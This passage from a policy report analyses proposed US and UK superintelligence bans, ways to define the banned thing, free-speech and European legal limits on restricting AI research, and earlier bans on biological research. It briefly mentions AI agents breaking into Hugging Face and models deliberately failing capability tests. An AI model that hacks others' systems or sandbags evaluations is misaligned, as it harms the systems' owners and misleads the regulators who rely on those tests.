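If the precursor rule survived, prosecutors would rarely need the definition of superintelligence. Any system that exceeded people in most domains could almost certainly also accelerate AI research, and evaluators can at least try to measure that ability.

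### The British definition

Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel's bill would restrict AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because the AI could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill doesn't define superintelligence by comparing it with people.

This definition avoids arguments over average adults and the number of domains. It also describes the loss of human control, which many supporters of a ban fear most. Because the definition concerns what a system could do, a company couldn't escape it by promising that its AI was obedient.

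However, the definition could cover AI that is far from superintelligent. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a private company. Similar agents that could disable police communications or the computers controlling the electricity grid might qualify, even if they were worse than a schoolchild at most other things. Someone who fears a loss of control would probably want to ban those agents too, but Parliament would then be banning dangerous hacking systems under the name of a ban on superintelligence.

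The phrase "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" also leaves a lot to ministers' judgment, and British judges have traditionally given the government considerable latitude on national security. Such discretion would make the ban easier to enforce, but would also make it easier for a minister to stop one company and spare a competitor.

The American bill uses "precursor" to mean an ability of a finished system, while the British bill uses it to mean a resource or input. The British approach could work earlier, because an inspector can look for an input before anyone trains a model. But almost everything that goes into AI could contribute to superintelligence, including chips, electricity and machine learning textbooks, so a regulator would have to choose which inputs to control.

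### Banning something nobody has built

Some lawyers object that both bills define superintelligence by its outcome. Nobody knows whether a training run will produce a superintelligence until the system exists, and even then the company can argue that its system doesn't qualify. It could point to tasks at which the system still fails, or to the fact that the system has never tried to overthrow anyone. Conclusive evidence might not appear until the system causes the catastrophe that the law was supposed to prevent.

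Defining a banned thing by its effects can work well in other areas. For years, sellers of "legal highs" evaded British drug laws by slightly altering the molecules that the laws named. Parliament responded with the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, under which altering the molecule no longer helps, because the Act bans the supply of almost anything that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt substances such as alcohol and caffeine. This approach is harder to apply to superintelligence. A chemist can safely test a small sample of a new drug, but there is no safe way to test whether an AI can disempower humanity.

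The American bill partly addresses the objection by punishing attempts to break the law. A company that announced it was building superintelligence could therefore be guilty before it succeeded. Companies would mostly respond by describing their goals differently.

The bill also punishes recklessness, as Reason points out. In American criminal law, this usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A prosecutor could use a company's own warnings as evidence that its managers knew what they might be creating. The heads of AI companies talk openly about catastrophe, which would help prosecutors, but the threat of prosecution might make them stop. Regulators would lose useful information if companies became afraid to publish their estimates of the risk.

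A law could also shift the burden of proof to the developer, so that uncertainty counts against it. The MIRI draft does this with a presumption against anyone who exceeds its training limits, and Tegmark would do it by requiring companies to show that they can control a system. This is reasonable as a licensing condition but much harder to defend in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove the crime.

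### Other ways to define the forbidden thing

A compute threshold is far less vague than the word "superintelligence", and the American threshold would not affect most researchers. At full speed, 1,000 H100 chips would need about 16 weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations. The difficulty is deciding which operations to count. Suppose a company trains one model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and uses its answers to train a second with 2 × 10²⁴. Each run is below a threshold of 10²⁵, but together they exceed it. Drafters could count both runs, but they would then need a rule for companies that train a model on text written by someone else's AI.

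Cheaper chips also make a fixed threshold outdated, because more harmless systems will exceed it. The annual adjustment in the American bill could fix either this problem or the one caused by better algorithms, but not both at once, because the first requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it.

**Listed capabilities.** A law that lists forbidden capabilities can name the dangers directly. The list would go out of date slowly, since help with a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in ten years. The descriptions can be vague, as "greatly accelerate" is in the American list. A regulator could replace that phrase with a test, such as whether researchers finish a set of tasks in half the time when they use the model. But a company could train its model to do badly on the test, or a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. A list also misses dangers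 that nobody has thought of.

A ban on a specific method, such as a training objective, gives researchers clear notice but encourages them to find another method. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which shows how hard it is to find the right level of precision. According to Reason, the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it.

Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. If a statute used that definition, a company could employ one engineer to approve the AI's decisions and claim that humans were still involved. A statute that covered any use of AI to help build better AI would outlaw ordinary coding assistants at AI companies. A drafter could try a narrower ban, such as one on letting AI choose and run experiments without a person reviewing each one. But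 as the AI got faster, the person would have less time for each review and could end up approving everything.

Amodei's waiting period, between when a company finishes a model and when it first uses the model to develop a successor, is easier to define than a ban on self-improvement. An inspector would need only those two dates, although someone would still have to decide when a model is finished. The rule would delay self-improvement but leave it legal, so it is better suited to a slowdown than to a ban.

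**Licensing.** Legislators can also let a regulator set and update the details. A company unsure about a project could ask the regulator, which could respond to a new form of evasion in weeks instead of waiting for another law. Assembly amendments to SB 1047, the California AI bill that failed in 2024, would have let a new state body update the definition of a "covered model", but only from 2027. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would be at least nine times as efficient by then, so a regulator needs this power from the start.

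The drawback is that the law becomes only as strict as the people who apply it. The president would normally choose the head of a new federal department, and Trump has said that his government will "only encourage superintelligence". A head he appointed could approve nearly everything. A ban in the statute itself would be more durable because only Congress could undo it, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

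| What the law names | Vagueness | Easiest evasion | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | High | Deny that the system qualifies | Slow |
| Compute | Low | Divide the work between several models | Fast |
| Capabilities | Medium to high | Make the model fail the test | Slow |
| Methods | Low if narrow, high if broad | Use another method | Fast |
| Whatever a regulator lists | Depends on the regulator | Lobby the regulator, or hide the work | Slow if the regulator keeps up |

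A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. A compute threshold could determine who needs a licence, and capability tests could help the regulator decide whether to grant it. Prison could be reserved for people who knowingly trained a model above the published threshold without a licence. A jury would only have to decide whether the defendant had done that, and could leave the meaning of superintelligence to the regulator.

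The American bill already contains most of these parts. Its weakness is that it also makes violations of its vaguest rules punishable by prison. Even together, these parts would miss dangerous work below the threshold, so the MIRI draft also restricts research.

### What happened to the bills

Neither bill has become law. The American one is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both were in committee in early November, according to Landes. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the American bill in a personal capacity. Some campaigners for AI safety were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

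The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. When Sanders and Casar reintroduce theirs, they can correct the wording. Democrats won both chambers in November, and at least one other member of the House, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause, a regulator and a permanent ban. But Landes doubts that all Democrats would vote for 20-year prison sentences. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to pass the Senate, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by Trump.

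The 70-plus MPs and peers who support Sobel's bill make up roughly one in twenty members of the UK Parliament. Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's general principles, was set for 13 November. The government's view that a ban is the wrong approach matters more than the number of supporters, because this is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

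Casar's separate bill against recursive self-improvement may have better prospects. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it a priority for the new Congress and said it might attract some Republicans.

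## Do free speech and academic freedom protect AI research?

If Congress banned a line of AI research, somebody would challenge the ban in court, mainly under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. No court has ruled on such a ban, so lawyers have to reason from cases about hydrogen bombs, encryption and 3D-printed guns.

American courts would treat three parts of a research project differently. Running an experiment, such as training a model, is mostly conduct, while publishing the method in a paper is speech. Releasing code or a trained model falls in between, because people can read code as well as run it. The government would have to defend a ban on each of these separately.

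### How US courts review limits on speech

A court first asks whether a law restricts speech. If it doesn't, the government usually needs only a rational reason for the law, and it nearly always wins.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than that interest requires. Most laws fail this test. Laws that restrict speech regardless of its content get intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) illustrates the difference with public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in them would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on broadcasting them after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny.

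Courts also use a form of intermediate scrutiny when a law aimed at conduct happens to limit expression. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government wanted to keep the draft running smoothly and would have punished him whatever he thought of the war.

A prior restraint is the hardest kind of limit on speech to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam. Two justices wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts are strict partly because the public never sees what the government has stopped, and so can't judge whether the danger was real. Another reason is that an editor who disobeys a court order usually can't argue in defense that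 the order was unconstitutional, whereas an editor charged under a criminal law can challenge that law at trial.

### The "born secret" rule

The closest American precedent for banning the spread of scientific knowledge is the Atomic Energy Act. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is secret before any official has seen it. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have produced Restricted Data. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government argued that a writer's original work was Restricted Data in the same way. Disclosing the data is a crime if the person has reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

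In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a small magazine that planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret". Its author, Howard Morland, said he had found everything in public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to print the technical parts. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but he concluded that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find elsewhere.

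Warren admitted that the article probably wouldn't enable someone to build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get the bomb sooner. He based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk", since wrongly silencing the magazine could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they contained history at least three years old and no specific statute had forbidden their disclosure.

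*The Progressive* appealed, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. The magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to EBSCO. The born-secret rule is still law, and Warren's order is the only ruling that directly addresses whether the First Amendment allows it.

### Encryption code and printable guns

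In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of strong encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle in a paper and as source code (the version of a program that people write and read). The State Department refused permission for both, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

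The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no review by a judge. But the ruling never became binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the State Department settled by letting Bernstein post his work.

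Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same restrictions because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. The court sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful.

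These cases left governments plenty of room to regulate what code does, although people often summarise them as "code is speech". In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can speak to each other through code. It still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock them.

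The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) gives programmers even less protection. New Jersey had made it a crime to send unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. A company that publishes such files argued that all computer code is protected. The judges held that the First Amendment covers code only when somebody uses it to express something. They borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank, even to teach others how to do it. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the code's purpose and what it communicates. The company lost because it hadn't supplied those facts.

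In August, Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further evidence that it is expressive. In September, the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court turns down most petitions even after asking for a response, but if it took this one, its answer would shape any later case about AI.

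### A ban on training runs

A ban on very large training runs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The code that starts a training run gives instructions to a computer, and the Second Circuit held in *Corley* that such instructions are never protected speech. A rule against all training above 10²⁵ operations also applies regardless of what the model is about, so a judge who thought training was partly expressive would probably still use intermediate scrutiny. That test requires an important government interest, and Mark and Scher note that courts have counted highway safety as one. Preventing AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in July, should count too.

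The companies' best argument is that training produces something people use to speak. Courts have protected some acts that come before speech, such as filming the police in public, because a right to publish films would be worth little if the state could ban cameras. However, a compute cap would leave people free to write with existing models, smaller models or no model. The argument would be much stronger against a ban on training any language model.

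A ban that depends on the researcher's aim is legally riskier. Suppose two university groups run the same small experiment, and only one is looking for a route to superintelligence. Intent often matters in criminal law, but if the experiment is harmless, a judge might conclude that the state is punishing one group for its ideas.

Vague wording is a problem even if training isn't speech, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. The Third Circuit upheld the gun-file law against a vagueness challenge because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even when the answer is hard to find. The American superintelligence bill's ban on systems with abilities that "could lead to" superintelligence would be much harder to defend, since experts disagree about which abilities could do so.

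### A ban on publishing algorithms

A general ban on publishing AI algorithms would probably fail in court. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. If the government classified AI research as secret, they expect courts to treat enforcement as a classic prior restraint. They expect this even though Scher helped draft the MIRI treaty and so has good reason to hope such a scheme would be lawful.

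The government would cite *The Progressive*, but nobody in 1979 doubted that hydrogen bombs worked, whereas Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-in at Hugging Face has since given the government an example of harm, although not of irreparable harm to the country. Many steps would also separate a paper from a disaster. Suppose a paper describes a method that cuts training costs by 5%. Someone would still have to combine it with other methods, obtain enough chips and train a model that nobody could control, so it would be difficult to call the danger direct or immediate.

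Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. This would avoid a prior restraint in the usual sense, an order issued in advance, but the law would still single out a subject and so face strict scrutiny. The law would also be hard to tailor narrowly, because a better way to train chatbots may also improve medical software.

A more recent case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), helps the government more. An organisation wanted to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and the Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that courts may accept speculative future harm as a compelling reason to limit speech. But the law in that case covered only help given to the designated groups or coordinated with them, and people could still write whatever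 they liked independently. So the case would support a ban on advising a covert project much better than a ban on publishing a paper.

This makes the limits on publishing and teaching the part of the MIRI draft most vulnerable to legal challenge. A treaty wouldn't protect those limits, because treaties can't override constitutional rights, as a plurality of the Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

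### A ban on releasing trained models

Rozenshtein argues there is no general right to distribute a trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a skilled engineer can't learn much by reading them, and people use them mainly to make a computer do something. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Mark and Scher say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, but the Third Circuit points out that the judges expressed no opinion on the question because they had no evidence of how people used object code. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when one programmer sends it to another. Scientists who study how models work also share weights with each other for their research.

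Rozenshtein accepts some exceptions, such as releasing weights to protest AI regulation, although he thinks the government could still restrict this for an important reason unrelated to the message. He also compares AI models to video games. The government can't ban the sale of a game merely because its object code isn't speech, since players have rights too. But most people use chatbots through a company's website and never need the weights.

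A ban on releasing model weights would probably be lawful if it depended on what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, rather than on the opinions it expressed. But the ban would do little to stop research inside the company that trained the model.

### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

In 2025 the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech was "not prepared" to say that it is, and the parties later settled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), Lyons argues that many outputs are protected. TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation, defends the same view in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). In a statement about the paper, TechFreedom says that even bans on AI companions for minors would fail strict scrutiny.

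Mark and Scher take a middle position. They doubt that a model has rights of its own, but think a person who uses one to write is still speaking. Readers have rights as well. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, for example. Courts will soon have to say more about this, because one tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?*

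Free speech and academic freedom probably matter less for a ban on large training runs than the attention they get suggests. Such a ban may be like the safety rules for a newspaper's printing press, which apply even though the First Amendment protects what the newspaper prints.

Free speech protection matters much more for a ban on optimising humans, because the purpose of that ban is to stop models from influencing people. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that a state can't burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A law against training persuasive models would therefore be very hard to defend in court, but a law against rewarding models for their users' reactions would be easier to defend, since it would apply whatever the model said.

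Peters gives a further argument for such a law in *Machine Manipulation*: social media companies that let AI choose what users see deserve less protection than a human editor, because they give up some control over the choice and the AI can manipulate users' behaviour and preferences. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated many of the platforms' choices about posts as protected, but it left open whether a feed that responds only to how users behave is protected too. A recommender trained purely on clicks is very close to such a feed.

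### Licences and compulsory reports

Congress could require a licence to train or release a model instead of banning the work. Mark and Scher regard this as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify any refusal. The licensing rules challenged in *Bernstein* lacked most of these safeguards.

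Judges distrust officials who have a lot of discretion over speech, so an AI regulator would need clear standards, which are difficult to combine with the flexibility it would also need. Congress could give the regulator wide discretion over the size of training runs, which are mostly conduct rather than speech, and very little over papers.

Even a law that only requires companies to disclose information can be challenged on free speech grounds. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish information about their training data, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that this compels it to speak. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law but said that xAI might well win eventually, according to LawAI. An appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator would probably be easier to defend, since the public would never see the reports.

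### Funding, exports and chips

Governments can avoid much of this argument by refusing to fund research. The US government can decide what its grants are for, and it has paused funding for some virus experiments on that basis. But it can't use a grant to control what scientists say outside the funded project, and its power over publication within the project is also limited. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract term that let the government block Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart.

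Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in California can count as exporting it to the student's country. However, the rules exempt fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. If a training method were on the control list, a university team that planned to publish it could still discuss it with a Chinese student without a licence, but a company engineer might need a licence to share a secret version.

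Today's export controls are a poor way to stop algorithmic progress because the exemption protects the researchers who spread their methods most widely. Controls on models would fit the export-control system better. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

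Chips are constitutionally the safest target for regulation. Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, so Congress could probably license large clusters as it licenses other dangerous equipment, but it would need to apply the licensing rules evenly. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it singled out the press. A chip licence that applied only to companies whose chatbots criticised the government would fail for similar reasons.

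### Science as a right in Europe

European constitutions protect research itself, so a scientist there would not have to argue that an experiment is a kind of speech. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom must be respected. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that Hungary had violated Article 13 by imposing conditions that drove Central European University out of Budapest.

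Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects the freedom of research and teaching. Legislators can restrict this freedom only for a reason that comes from the constitution itself, such as protecting the right to life, whereas they can restrict many other rights for any reasonable purpose. The Constitutional Court defines science broadly, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth. That would cover most AI experiments, probably including many in company laboratories.

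But European judges balance this freedom against other interests through a proportionality test. They ask whether a ban has a legitimate aim, whether the ban would help achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. The question about milder measures would be the hardest for a government to answer, because a company would argue that licensing could prevent the same disasters.

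The government would not need to prove that disaster was imminent. In 2010 the German Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including crops grown for research, although scientists hadn't settled what the long-term risks were. The court said this uncertainty gave legislators a special duty of care. Germany has also banned some research on human embryos since 1991, with prison sentences of up to three years. So European courts would protect more AI research than American courts, but would probably accept weaker evidence of danger as a reason to restrict it.

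British judges have less power than either, because they can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can only declare that it conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, so the British superintelligence bill, if passed, would remain in force even after such a declaration.

### A right to compute, and a ban on working with China

Some American legislators want to give AI developers more protection than the Constitution does. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, the government can restrict privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies to chips, which the First Amendment probably doesn't cover.

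Montana's Act offers limited protection. It covers only lawful purposes, so a company could not rely on it to defend training that another law had made a crime. A later Montana legislature could repeal it, and it can't block a federal ban. The Act is more likely to hinder state agencies and local governments.

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with certain Chinese organisations, and would ban trade in AI technology with China. It doesn't need to define dangerous research, because it restricts whom scientists work with rather than what they study. *Holder* would give the government a precedent for restricting help to specific foreign groups. But the bill would also affect harmless joint projects, such as a model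 that spots diseases in crops.

### Which bans would survive?

| What the law forbids | United States | Germany and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, if licensing would not work as well |
| Small experiments with a forbidden aim | Doubtful | Doubtful without good evidence of danger |
| Publishing or teaching algorithms | Probably unlawful | Doubtful |
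| Releasing models with dangerous abilities | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

These are predictions about courts that have never heard such a case. For training runs, American judges would first have to decide whether training is speech. For publication, they would have to decide how certain a catastrophe must be before the government can ban it. Warren said that his order met the strict test from the Pentagon Papers, but in practice he compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If a judge believed that AI research carried a 10% risk of extinction, Warren's comparison would favour a ban on publication, but a judge who required that the damage must *surely* follow would reject it.

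## How earlier bans on scientific research worked

Governments and scientists have restricted several lines of biological research since the 1970s, through measures ranging from a voluntary request to an international treaty. These cases show whether researchers stop when their work is restricted, and the results have varied widely.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer.

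In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The biologists admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that the pause would delay some worthwhile science.

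The request had no legal force, but scientists everywhere followed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, the physician Cook-Deegan also wrote that he knew of no violation.

But the pause lasted only seven months. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) still called for scientists to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. A memo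 from NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded. Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

Scientists found the guidelines harder to follow than the pause, because by 1977 several laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, succeeded with a piece of carrier DNA that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently didn't understand the difference between approval and certification when he started. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and in May his laboratory's directors announced the result without mentioning the breach.

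A reporter for the journal *Science* revealed it in September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists then questioned how the group had worked so fast, since a team at Harvard was taking much longer over similar experiments. The official investigations led to no punishment. Almost two decades later, a judge in a patent case found facts that the investigators had missed.

Cook-Deegan found only one deliberate violation. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He lost several grants and his post as head of department.

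Scientists had good reasons to comply. They had proposed the pause themselves, they worried that a scandal would lead to harsher laws, and NIH paid for most of the research. NIH could also relax its guidelines as evidence came in, and within a few years the work looked much safer than people had feared.

### Embryo research and human cloning

The United States restricted research on human embryos mainly by refusing to pay for it. From 1980, the government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which creates embryos outside the body, because its rules required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Congress removed that requirement in 1993 but soon used the health budget to ban funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. It has renewed this ban every year since.

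Scientists with federal grants mostly obeyed the restrictions, but IVF research moved to private clinics funded by patients' fees. In 1988, Congress's technology office concluded that the federal government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer monitor the work. States could also replace lost federal funding. After President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion for it.

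Britain allowed embryo research but set a time limit. Under a 1990 law, researchers need a licence, and anyone who keeps a human embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days can go to prison for up to ten years. At around that age the embryo shows the first sign of a body plan and can no longer split into twins. The limit is somewhat arbitrary but easy to apply. Many other countries adopted it, and there is no publicly known breach.

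For its first 25 years, the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for about 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. Pressure to change it soon increased. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped its absolute ban on longer experiments in 2021. In late 2024, Britain's fertility regulator supported a 28-day limit, which would need a new law. Scientists have also built models from stem cells that closely resemble two-week-old embryos but don't count as embryos under the British Act.

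Governments were stricter about reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries made it a crime to clone a baby. The United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 UN declaration against human cloning is not binding. Even so, no birth of a cloned baby has been verified.

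The laws are probably only part of the reason no one is known to have cloned a person. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs, so anyone who tried the same method on people could expect many miscarriages and sick children. Also, few people wanted a clone.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

According to Cook-Deegan, every country that had addressed inherited changes to human DNA by 1997 had restricted them, but in different ways. Germany made them a crime, Britain refused to license them, and an NIH committee in the United States said it would not consider proposals for them "at present".

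The German law probably also criminalised a medical treatment, although its drafters had been worried about something quite different. In 1995, scientists proposed the treatment for women with diseased mitochondria, parts of the cell that carry a few genes of their own. A doctor would move the nucleus of the woman's egg into a healthy donor's egg, so that her child would not inherit the disease. Britain legalised a version of the treatment in 2015.

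In 2003, China's health ministry banned fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, altered embryos anyway to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child followed.

*MIT Technology Review* exposed the project in November 2018 after finding documents about it in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and He Jiankui then announced the births himself. Several American scientists already knew about his plans. Some had urged him to stop, but none made the plans public.

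In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, since editing embryos was not a crime. In 2021, China made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

Nobody has publicly confirmed another birth from an edited embryo, but investors are becoming interested. In 2025, an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely. The restrictions have faced little commercial pressure so far, so investor interest could test them more than He's experiment did.

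### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In the controversial kind, scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how a pandemic might begin. Two NIH-funded projects on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air caused alarm in 2011.

In October 2014, after several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it believed the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). NIH later allowed some of the projects to continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such research.

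People still disagree about whether the pause should have covered an experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH funded through the EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat virus. The altered virus could infect human cells. Critics say this was the kind of work the pause was meant to stop. Defenders reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment hadn't made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly agreed with the defenders, but it was a poor judge because it had funded the work.

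In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy within months. The agencies missed the deadlines, and in September Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The policy was released on 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition of such research.

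The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as weakening the effect of a vaccine or changing which species a microbe can infect. It forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Research that only might lead to such an outcome can go ahead after an independent review.

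Scientists have to classify their own projects first, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose existing grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

The policy doesn't stop privately funded research, and doing so would require legislation, according to a footnote. This is a large gap, because a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service puts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens in the private sector. The policy also permits purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new pathogens, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern.

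The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. It is too early to tell whether they will, because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance. The 2025 funding suspension remains in force until the agencies do so.

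### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It doesn't explicitly forbid research. States may also keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, so the legality of a laboratory that studies anthrax can depend on its purpose and how much anthrax it has. The treaty doesn't provide for routine inspections.

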